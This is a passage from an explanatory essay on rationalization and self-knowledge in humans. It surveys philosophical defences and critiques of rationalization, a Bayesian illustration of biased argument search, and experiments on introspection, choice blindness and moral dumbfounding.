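Schwitzgebel and Ellis also consider defences of rationalization. One is that intuition is sometimes more trustworthy than argument. For example, almost everyone knows that it is wrong to kill an unwilling person and use her organs to save five others. If our first argument for this fails, it makes sense to look for a better argument rather than doubt the conclusion.

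Someone who does this will seem to be rationalizing according to Test A, since she would keep her belief even if her argument failed. But Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not think she is rationalizing if she has good grounds for trusting her intuition, because the intuition is then not a distorting factor. They add in their blog post that she can openly say that she finds the killing intuitively wrong and that it is reasonable to rely on intuition about such matters. Other people can then challenge her on whether that reliance is reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Ellis admit that it can be hard to tell when trust in an intuition is justified, and that such trust may itself come from an earlier rationalization.

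Another defence is that a community benefits from committed advocates. Psychology may need some people who insist that almost all of the mind is innate and others who insist that almost all of it is learned, even if neither position fits the evidence well. Each side will find arguments that more balanced researchers would miss. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that this defence has some merit, but they think the harms outweigh the benefits, partly because the community also needs people to report honestly what persuades them.

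Advocates may not need to rationalize. A barrister can make the best case for her client without convincing herself that he is innocent, and a researcher could defend an unpopular theory while admitting that she thinks it is probably false. This defence of rationalization works only if people argue much better for what they believe than for what they don't, which is possible but needs evidence.

The third defence appeals to a distinction philosophers of science make between discovery, which is how a scientist came up with a hypothesis, and justification, which is how well the evidence supports it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream. Nobody thinks this counts against the structure, because chemists could test it. Similarly, it might not matter why a philosopher holds her views, as long as her colleagues throw out the bad arguments and keep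 the good ones.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis answer that it is much harder to recognise a good argument in moral philosophy than in chemistry. Bad arguments may also survive if most people in the field have the same bias. They mention Kant's argument that women and servants should not vote because their existence is "only inherence", meaning roughly that they depend on others. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that prejudice led him to this view, though they admit they are speculating. Readers who shared the prejudice would have been unlikely to notice how weak the argument was.

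Dana's wish also differs from Kekulé's dream in that it affects both her conclusion and how she assesses the arguments for it. The dream gave Kekulé an idea to test, but it did not make him more lenient when he looked at the evidence. The distinction between discovery and justification therefore protects a hypothesis with a strange origin, but not an assessment of the evidence that a wish has distorted.

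### How much of a shield rationalization provides

In *Rationalization*, a response to the blog post, Brandon Watson (2016) doubts that any of the four harms is serious. An argument works the same way whatever the speaker's motives, so we can seldom tell whether someone else is rationalizing, and we often can't tell whether we are. Watson thinks inquiry would have to be very fragile for such small, hidden differences in motive to damage it.

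Hidden differences can still do harm, just as a gas leak can harm people who can't smell it. But the objection reduces the practical value of knowing someone's real basis. Dana's friend could use that knowledge, but she will usually have to guess, and if she guesses wrong she will accuse Dana unfairly.

Watson also argues that overconfidence comes from bias, not from looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Ellis can agree, because they define rationalization as a biased search and accept that people often look for reasons afterwards without doing anything wrong.

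Another objection is that motives can change. A reason that starts as a rationalization may become someone's real reason, which Watson calls "convalidation". Schwitzgebel and Ellis, who call it "basis shifting", agree that a person is no longer rationalizing if she happens to find fully satisfactory grounds for her biased opinion and comes to base it on them. But they are wary of philosophers who admit to past bias and say that their unchanged views now rest on better grounds. Test A is useful here because someone whose basis has really shifted should be prepared to give up the view if the new grounds fail.

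Watson sees no problem with an opponent who responds to a refutation by looking for a new argument. He will refute that one too, and if he can't, the discussion has at least moved on from obviously incoherent arguments. This is a good answer if critics rarely miss a mistake. Suppose a critic overlooks the flaw in one bad argument out of twenty, and a rationalizer offers ten bad arguments. If the misses are independent, the chance that the critic misses at least one flaw is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The rationalizer needs only one argument to get through, and will probably remember that one and forget the other nine.

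Watson adds that people may discuss reasons to find arguments that both sides can use, and that what moves either side doesn't matter for this purpose. Two politicians might support the same bill for different private reasons and work together on a public case for it. He accepts that rationalization interferes with attempts to persuade people, but denies that rational discussion should be mainly about persuasion. However, Dana has an interest in losing a false belief even if her friend doesn't particularly want to persuade her.

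Watson considers the point about self-criticism the strongest of the four. But people often can't discover their real reasons, and then they can only explore various arguments. Ambardekar's good detective did much the same when he went back to the evidence instead of examining his own mind. Watson even suspects that arguments against rationalization may themselves be rationalizations. People may dislike rationalization because it often helps someone do wrong, and then look for intellectual faults to add to the moral one.

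Rationalization may also be easier to disrupt than Dana's case suggests, if rationalizers already half know that their reasons are poor. In *Rationalization as performative pretense*, D'Cruz (2014) takes an example from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father to help his half-sisters and intends to give them 3,000 pounds. But he and his wife Fanny tell each other that their son may one day need the money, that the father named no particular sum, and that the women will live very cheaply. They reduce the gift to half, then to a yearly payment to the women's mother, then to an occasional fifty pounds, and finally to neighbourly help.

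D'Cruz finds this puzzling. Most philosophers think that nobody can consciously form a belief by weighing considerations they regard as irrelevant to its truth. The Dashwoods are not stupid, and they must know that the low cost of the sisters' housekeeping doesn't settle what John promised, yet such considerations do affect their conclusion. D'Cruz suggests that the Dashwoods are pretending to deliberate. They copy the moves of an honest inquiry and treat their reasons as if they were sufficient, much as an actor immersed in a role treats its events as real. They needn't notice that they are doing this, and the resulting attitude guides their actions just as a belief would.

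If this is right, a critic may not need to know the Dashwoods' motive. A clear-sighted friend who questioned them closely could make them see what they already know about their reasons. D'Cruz recalls a student who argued that vegetarianism was immoral because plant-eating animals would starve if humans ate only plants, and another student only had to ask him whether he really thought so.

But people can also stop pretending by coming to believe what they pretended, which is worse. D'Cruz worries about this happening to habitual rationalizers who have no honest friends. He also thinks many cases fall between honest inquiry and pretence, like that of the detective who follows every lead except the ones that might incriminate his son. Mitchell seems to be another, since he probably does think the commentary he found is good.

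### Starting from a fixed conclusion

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, makes a more general argument against reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance. In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and signs on the boxes give some evidence of which one. A "clever arguer", who works for whoever pays most, writes "Therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B. In the companion essay *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky contrasts him with a curious inquirer who lists all the signs, weighs them, and only then writes down a probability, such as 85%.

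Yudkowsky argues in *The Bottom Line* that once an arguer has written his conclusion, nothing he adds above it can make it more likely to be true. If the owner of box B paid him to conclude that it holds the diamond, his conclusion is evidence about who paid him, not about where the diamond is.

This is an objection to choosing a conclusion by a bad method, not to choosing it before finding arguments for it. A contributor to a discussion called *Against the Bottom Line* said that everyone uses some method to reach a conclusion, and that the quality of the method matters. A driver might decide whether to have her brakes repaired by applying physics, following the car's manual or consulting a Ouija board. Her safety depends on that decision, and even clever arguments she thinks of afterwards will not make faulty brakes work.

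This example uses invented numbers to show how much a biased search can matter. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone looks for arguments. If the claim is true, someone who searches neutrally has a 0.8 chance of finding an argument that convinces her, and if it is false, she has a 0.2 chance. Someone who wants the claim to be true searches longer and is easier to satisfy, so her chances are 0.95 and 0.76.

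After finding a convincing argument, each searcher should multiply the even starting odds by the ratio of the two chances. For the neutral searcher, this ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. For the biased searcher, it is 0.95 / 0.76 = 1.25, so the odds are 1.25 to 1, or a probability of about 0.56.

| | Neutral search | Biased search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a convincing argument if the claim is true | 0.8 | 0.95 |
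| Chance of finding one if the claim is false | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Confidence warranted after finding one | 0.8 | About 0.56 |
| Confidence warranted after finding none | 0.2 | About 0.17 |

In an example with 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the neutral searcher finds convincing arguments for 80 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, so 80 of her 100 arguments have true conclusions. The biased searcher finds convincing arguments for 95 true claims and 76 false ones, so only 95 of her 171 arguments have true conclusions. She finds more arguments, but each is weaker evidence that its conclusion is true.

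If the biased searcher thinks she searched neutrally, she will be 0.8 confident when only 0.56 is warranted. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe this overconfidence, and she may feel no different from the neutral searcher. The clever arguer is the extreme case. He would find an argument for box B wherever the diamond was, so the mere fact that he has produced one should leave our confidence at 0.5.

The calculation is the same whether the conclusion or the argument came first, which supports Watson's point that the harm comes from bias. A mathematician who is convinced of a theorem before she looks for a proof is no worse off, as long as her conviction doesn't make her accept bad proofs.

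### Arguments that anyone can check

In the illustration, we know only that a search produced an argument which convinced the searcher. But suppose we can examine the argument ourselves, and it is a proof whose premises we can verify are true and whose steps we can verify are valid. Nobody can find such a proof of a false claim, however biased they are. A neutral searcher might find a proof of a true claim with probability 0.3 and a biased searcher with probability 0.6, but both would find a proof of a false claim with probability 0. So once we have checked the proof, we should be certain of the claim, whoever found it.

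Another essay by Yudkowsky, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, applies a similar idea to expertise. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks without explaining it, we can reasonably believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. But when people set out their arguments in detail, we can judge the arguments, and who is speaking matters less. One fact "screens off" another if, once we know the first, we learn nothing more from the second. In this sense, a fully checked argument screens off the motive of the person who found it.

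The psychologist Wim De Neys describes reasons of this kind in a commentary on Cushman's paper. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though many people think it costs 10. When researchers ask for an immediate answer, people who are good at such problems often get it right but can't justify it until they are given time to think. Their justification didn't produce their answer, but anyone can check that 5 cents and $1.05 make $1.10.

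Few arguments about ethics or politics are like this. Even a list of true facts can mislead if the person who compiled it left things out. We can confirm that box B has every mark the clever arguer mentions without learning about the marks he omitted, which favour box A. We could safely ignore his motive only if we also checked what he left out.

The benzene defence is therefore right about arguments that readers can check completely. With other arguments, readers must trust something, such as the writer's choice of evidence or sense of what is plausible, so it helps to know what influenced the writer.

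### What Cushman and Summers say in favour of rationalizing

Cushman, who is mainly interested in actions, argues that rationalization evolved because it is useful. In his sense, a person rationalizes by inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational, and may then adopt them. The invented reasons did not cause the action. But much of what people do is guided by instincts, habits and social norms, which contain information that people have never put into words.

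Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. The infant did not believe that heights are dangerous, but might form that belief afterward to make sense of what it did. The belief didn't cause the action, but it is true and will be useful later. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction".

The benefit of rationalizing an action depends on where the action came from. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, knows that they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room by mistake. If she explains this by deciding that the cookies must be in the living room, she gains a false belief. He also describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking that they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more,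 although they had nothing to learn from a choice they had not made. Cushman claims only that rationalizing is beneficial on average.

In their reply, Ellis and Schwitzgebel argue that Cushman describes one form of rationalization but omits the one people usually complain about. Dana rationalizes a moral judgement before she walks away with the money, perhaps as a condition of taking it. It is unclear what useful information she could get from her wish to be $19 richer. Another commentator, Jesse Graham, points out that the stories a group tells to justify its actions can make it more loyal and orderly but less truthful. His example is Americans who justified atrocities with the doctrine of manifest destiny, the idea that the United States was meant to spread across the continent.

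The philosopher Jesse Summers claims that rationalizing has two other benefits. When someone explains why she did something, she endorses a kind of reason that she can act on again. If I say that I bought a book so that I could write in it, I imply that this is a sensible reason for buying books, unlike the colour of the cover. Rationalizing therefore helps people work out which reasons they are willing to act on consistently. Gascón makes a similar point about the councillor who committed herself to caring about cost.

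The other benefit is that reasons give actions more meaning. A woman who stops eating meat because her best friend has stopped may say she did it for ethical reasons, which gives her choice more meaning than saying she just doesn't eat meat. In time she may find those reasons convincing and act on them, making her explanation true. Summers accepts that the harms of rationalization may still outweigh these benefits.

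The woman's explanation helps her only if she follows its implications. She is treating her ethical reasons as reasons if she goes on to consider whether they also apply to eggs and leather, but not if she eats meat again as soon as her friend does.

### Whether the shield makes a belief less justified

Overconfidence is a fault in a belief as it stands now. If someone is 0.8 confident but her search justifies only 0.56, she is too confident even if nobody ever argues with her.

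Blocked criticism is different, because a belief can be shielded from criticism and still be justified. The woman who read her brother's anger from his face, but said she could tell from a curt remark, will not change her mind when a friend gives an innocent explanation for the remark. Her real basis is as well hidden as Dana's, but it is a good one, and a causal theorist or a reliabilist could still count her as justified. It would be odd to say that misdescribing her reason made her less justified.

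A shield can indirectly lower a belief's justification when people become more confident because the belief has survived criticism. Suppose two economists have each defended the same theory against objections for ten years. The first would have given it up if an objection had succeeded against her arguments, while the second would have found new arguments and kept it. The survival of the first economist's belief is some evidence for the theory. The second would have kept her belief whether the theory was true or false, so its survival is no evidence for the theory. If that survival has made her more confident, she is now overconfident, partly because of the shield.

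Reliabilists may give this shielding more weight, depending on which process they assess. Goldman assessed what sustains a belief as well as what first produced it. If the process includes replacing each refuted argument with another, it will tend to preserve false beliefs that criticism would otherwise remove. A belief kept this way for years could then be less justified than it was at first, even if it began with a reliable perception.

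We don't need this argument to explain what was wrong with Dana's belief at the newsstand. She accepted bad reasons because she wanted the money, and there was no critic to evade. The argument matters the following week, if her friend shows her that all those reasons were bad and she still thinks she was entitled to the $20.

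## Whether people can tell what caused their beliefs

Dana's friend could ask her what makes her think she may keep the money, but her answer would help only if she knew. Kornblith doubts that people in her position do know. Much of the evidence for this doubt goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their own judgements by working out a plausible cause, as anyone else could, rather than by observing the actual one.

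### Stockings, detergents and a teacher's accent

Nisbett and Wilson discovered by accident that position affected which stockings people chose. They had been trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of clothes in a shop. The 52 passers-by who compared the identical pairs chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. In a similar study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right. In both studies, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they reach the end.

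In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pair was meant to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect.

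People also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. They found it just as moving as the others did, but 86% of those who read the description said the description had increased the emotional impact.

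An older experiment by Norman Maier found both kinds of mistake. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach both at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically realised within 45 seconds that they could turn a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that this hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

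In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested whether people can tell which of their judgements influenced another. They showed each of 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian instructor. In one he was friendly and enthusiastic, and in the other he was cold and distrusted his students. On an eight-point scale, students rated his likeability an average of 5.48 in the friendly version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most who saw the friendly version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and about half liked his accent. Most who saw the cold version found all three irritating.

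The researchers then asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold version tended to say that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the students had cause and effect backwards.

To check that the teacher looked the same in both interviews, Nisbett and Wilson showed them without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The silent films could not show whether his accent was harsher when he was being cold. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that the students who saw the cold version may have been partly right that his accent made them like him less, if it was unattractive to begin with. In that case, the students who saw the friendly version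 would be the ones who were mistaken, because they thought the accent had made no difference.

### Knowing no more than an observer

If people guess at the causes of their judgements, outsiders should be able to guess equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her excellent academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how each of the five factors had affected their judgements. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such factors would affect their own judgements.

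Nisbett and Wilson report the results as correlations, where 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means that one measure tends to be lower when the other is higher.

| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with actual effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
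| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson argue that everyone in a culture knows what is supposed to count as evidence of intelligence, so readers could get the causes right without looking inward. When the causes were less obvious, readers and observers made much the same mistakes.

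This result suggests that if someone like Anna says her high marks convinced her, she is probably right, because it is common knowledge that high marks are evidence of a high grade. But the same common knowledge would lead Barry to say, wrongly, that his marks convinced him.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed the switch immediately in about 13% of these trials, and in no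 more than 26% even counting people who later said they had suspected something.

The participants who didn't notice the switch explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The earrings can't have caused his choice, so this is stronger evidence of confabulation than the stocking study provides. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

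They also compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices, and found the two equally emotional, specific and certain. A listener therefore can't use a speaker's confidence to tell a real reason from an invented one. The explanations people gave for their real choices may still be true, since people can be as confident in a true explanation as in a false one.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) found a similar effect with moral opinions, which matter more than a preference between two strangers' faces. They gave 160 people a paper survey with a hidden mechanism that reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. When the researchers went through the answers with them, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. However, some of them may not have held firm opinions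 on these questions, and so may have had no established reasons to misreport.

### Standards that change with the case

Some studies look for bias in the standards people apply, without asking what caused their judgements. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe one by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002), who asked people to assess college applicants. Some applicants had high entrance test scores but mediocre school records, and others had the reverse. Photographs showed whether each applicant was Black or white. Raters who had scored high on an earlier measure of prejudice tended to judge the Black applicants more harshly.

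The raters also ranked the importance of the admission criteria. The more prejudiced raters tended to rank test scores above school achievement when the Black applicant had low test scores, and school achievement above test scores when the Black applicant had a mediocre school record. Less prejudiced raters did not show this pattern.

Prejudice could influence Jim's choice of standard on his hiring committee in the same way. Both admission criteria are respectable, so each ranking seems reasonable by itself. The bias appears only when someone compares rankings across applicants. But the study does not show that the raters were wrong about which criterion they relied on. A rater who said that test scores decided her ranking might have been right, even if prejudice made her give them so much weight.

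Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) also found that the order in which professional philosophers saw moral dilemmas affected their verdicts and which general principles they later endorsed. In one dilemma, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In another, he can save them only by pushing someone into its path. The principles included the doctrine of double effect, which roughly holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. A philosopher might sincerely cite the doctrine to explain why the cases differ, when she accepts it partly because the order in which she saw them made them seem different.

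The psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues (2002) found that people think they are less prone to common biases than others are, and called this the "bias blind spot". In one study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read about how a bias could have affected their ratings, but most still insisted that the ratings were accurate. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites evidence that children also have this blind spot, and that adults have it when judging how objectively they process information about criminal cases.

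Pronin's explanation is that people judge other people's bias by their behaviour, but look for their own bias in their thoughts and motives. When they find none there, they take this as a sign that they are objective. If bias usually works unconsciously, this check will reassure biased and unbiased people alike.

### Objections to the experiments

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their experiments. People may have denied that position affected their choice of stockings because they didn't want to look foolish. The researchers had also chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, so the experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. (The researchers' own predictions about what would have an effect were no more accurate than the participants' reports.) They also accepted that people might do better if they paid attention to their thinking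 as it happened, or had some training in introspection.

They also accepted that the hidden influence may not have been the most important one. On average, about 20% of the students who had memorised the relevant word pair gave the expected answer, compared with 10% of those who had not seen it. By those figures, about half of the students who said "Tide" after memorising the pair would probably have said it anyway. A student who explained that her mother uses Tide may therefore have been right. Even if the word pair did influence her, it may have done so only because she already knew the brand from home.

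*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the way people have interpreted the stocking study for a different reason. It argues that introspection is supposed to reveal how someone decides, but critics test whether it reveals what caused that process. Suppose being last in the row made the rightmost pair look slightly finer to a shopper, and she chose it because it looked finer. If she says so, she has described her decision correctly, even though she doesn't know why the stockings looked finer.

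This defends the shopper's introspection but does little to help her check her belief. Her reason is mistaken, because the four pairs were identical. To discover this, she would have to learn about the effect of position or examine the stockings again in a different order.

Other critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that the readers had access to what had influenced them.

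The design of that experiment made it hard to detect such knowledge. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so Nisbett and Bellows could measure only the average effect of each factor. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader reported her own reaction correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be zero. If observers' guesses were also evenly divided, their average would be zero too. They would then seem to know as much as the readers, even though only the readers knew how they themselves had reacted.

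In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, a commentary on Cushman's defence of rationalization, Stafford (2020) argues that experiments have found only small effects and reveal little about how common or lasting rationalization is. He also thinks some supposed examples could be people knowingly responding to reasons. The objection about small effects has some force against the word-pair study, where the pairs did not change most students' answers, but less against the choice blindness experiments, where people missed most of the switches. But those experiments require a conjuring trick, so they don't show how often people confabulate without one.

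### People who know how they chose

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, avoided the problem with averages by having each person make 100 choices. In two studies, people chose between imaginary rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer for one of their choices. The researchers recruited 300 people for each study, used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, and compared the estimates with what the person reported.

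The average correlations between estimated and reported weights were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, and 0.57 for films. Many of the renters had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the figures for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method, such as whether they had used shortcuts to simplify the decision. Between 35% and 47% described it completely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

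Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim about observers. They showed each new participant all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and paid a bonus for working out how that person decided. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who made the choices. Those people evidently knew something about themselves that an attentive observer couldn't work out. The results also surprised specialists. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction for the correlation was only 0.44.

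This may not be introspection in the strict sense. Someone who has always hated traffic noise could report that traffic mattered to her without having observed her decisions. Morris and colleagues found that observers were no more accurate when their backgrounds resembled the chooser's, which counts against some explanations of this kind, but a person can know her own tastes far better than a stranger of the same age and sex does. For a causal theorist, it makes little difference how she knows, because her stated reason is a real one if traffic did influence her.

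The researchers told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, and listed all the possible influences on the screen. Shoppers comparing stockings had neither advantage. Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate. So the people who know how they chose may not be the ones who feel sure that they know.

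In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks that produce 11 well-known biases, including the halo effect, and asked whether and how each bias had influenced them. The correlation between these reports and the actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45. This is well short of full awareness, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that people cannot detect their biases at all. In *Introspecting visual biases*, Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026) found that people also have some awareness of errors in what they see. For example, people who underestimated the number of dots on a screen could correctly say that their estimates were too low.

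Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose between imaginary high schools and then say how much weight they had given features such as graduation rates and test results. Across four studies, the average correlation between stated and actual weights was between 0.34 and 0.54. In the first study it was 0.52. Simulated choosers who knew their own weights perfectly scored only 0.79 in that study, because the method of estimating weights is imprecise. Parents of high-school children did no better than other people. In 16% to 21% of decisions, the weights people stated predicted a different choice from the weights they had actually used.

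These correlations are not directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, who correlated each person's actual and stated weights across different features. Cash and Oppenheimer took one feature at a time and correlated its actual and stated weights across different people. This invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Each cell gives the actual weight, then the stated weight, as percentages.

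| | Location | Size | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 70, says 50 | 20, says 30 | 10, says 20 |
| Omar | 60, says 60 | 25, says 25 | 15, says 15 |
| Chloe | 50, says 70 | 30, says 20 | 20, says 10 |

All three people know that location mattered most to them and traffic least, and the correlation between each person's stated and actual weights is at least 0.98. But of the three people, Lena gave location the most weight and claims to have given it the least, while Chloe gave it the least and claims to have given it the most. Across the three people, the correlation between stated and actual weights is −1 for location, and the same is true for size and traffic. People may therefore know what mattered most in their decision without knowing whether it mattered more to them than to others.

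Farber (2026) found even less awareness. 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that differed in nine features, then ranked the features by importance. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the feature that had most influenced their choices, compared with about 11% expected by chance. But 27 choices is not many for estimating the influence of nine features, so estimation errors may explain some of the mismatches.

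### Missing an influence and being wrong about every reason

Someone who overlooks one influence on a belief may still be right about the others. Suppose a manager believes an applicant will do the job well and says her references persuaded him. They did, but so did her good looks, which he doesn't mention. His explanation is true but incomplete. The man who mentioned the earrings, by contrast, gave a reason that had no influence on his choice.

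On McCain's account, the manager's belief may still be properly based on the references. It depends on whether the references would have convinced him without her looks. Experiments that show only that people didn't notice an influence don't usually establish this, so they don't show that the influence made anyone's belief unjustified.

The distinction also matters when officials judge whether someone is honest. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026) discusses an earlier study of 89 refugee decisions. When adjudicators concluded that a claimant was lying, they often assumed that people understand their own mental processes and can explain them. But an honest claimant may be unable to explain why she remembered one detail and forgot another.

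Kornblith draws two conclusions that need different evidence. The first is that looking inward is a poor way to check a belief for bias. To support this, he only needs to show that people often miss influences that matter and are reassured when they find nothing. The evidence supports this fairly well for influences that people wouldn't think of, such as the order of stockings in a row, though the study of 11 biases suggests that people notice more when asked about a particular influence.

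His other conclusion, that epistemologists shouldn't take reasons for belief very seriously, holds only if the reasons people give are mostly unconnected with what influenced them. Choice blindness experiments show that people can invent such reasons without noticing, but the renters in Morris's studies were usually right about what had mattered to them. Most of this research concerns people's preferences and their impressions of others, so it is only indirect evidence about beliefs based on arguments or data.

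Accurate reports do not rule out bias, however. A prejudiced rater may correctly say that she rejected a Black applicant because of his test scores, and that she gave them more weight than his school record. Morris and colleagues' method would count her report as accurate. To detect the prejudice, she or someone else would have to check how much weight she gave white applicants' test scores.

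## Whether refuting a stated reason changes the belief

People don't always know what their beliefs rest on, but another way to test a stated reason is to refute it. If the reason has no influence, the belief should not change.

Gascón and Ambardekar's defence of public argument leads to a different prediction. If other people examine our reasons better than we do, people should find more faults in an argument when they think it is someone else's than when they think it is their own.

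### Julie and Mark

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy interviewed about 30 University of Virginia students for *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), the best-known test of whether refutation changes moral beliefs. They told the students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while on holiday from college. Both use contraception, and both enjoy the sex. They never do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

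The interviewer asked whether this was OK and then argued with anyone who said it wasn't. If a student mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, for example, the interviewer pointed out that the couple had used two forms of birth control. The proportion who thought it was OK rose only from 20% to 32%. Many of the others ended up saying they just knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. The researchers called this "moral dumbfounding", which means stubbornly keeping a moral judgement without having reasons for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt concluded that people condemn Julie and Mark because of a flash of revulsion and look for reasons only afterwards.

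In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) objected that the interviewer had not refuted the students' reasons. In the story, nobody is harmed, but readers may not believe that. Royzman and colleagues asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable it was that the relationship would not suffer, and the average rating was about 25.

They then repeated the interviews with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of the 21 changed their mind, and 15 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. The interviewer asked 17 of them about this inconsistency, and all agreed they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm would occur.

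In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to object. Of 53 students, only 14 believed both that Julie and Mark's act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 still said the act was not OK. When the researchers interviewed these four, one changed her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, a third said he had only been describing what society thinks, and only the fourth was dumbfounded.

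This is a strong objection to what Haidt concluded from the interviews, but it does not show that the students condemned Julie and Mark because they expected harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. Similarly, Barry may find his marks encouraging because he already hopes for an A.

### Whether people rely on the reasons they accept

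McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue in *Reasons or rationalizations* that accepting a reason is poor evidence of relying on it. They describe a man who turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded, the man accepts this reason too, saying "Yeah exactly!", but it isn't why he turned down the swim.

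Their largest study asked 502 people online about Julie and Mark. After reading counterarguments, 88 chose the answer that the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Excluding everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or thought that breaking norms is wrong in itself, as Royzman and colleagues had done, left only nine dumbfounded people. They made up just under 2% of the whole sample, about the same proportion as one student in 53.

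But this method also excluded 66 of the 125 people who had said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. These 66 accepted a reason for condemning the act but didn't condemn it, so accepting such a reason doesn't always lead people to condemn the act.

McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they had also mentioned the reason before anyone suggested it. To be excluded for citing harm, people also had to apply that reason consistently, for instance by condemning boxing and contact sports. By this standard, 69 people (about 14% of the sample) were dumbfounded.

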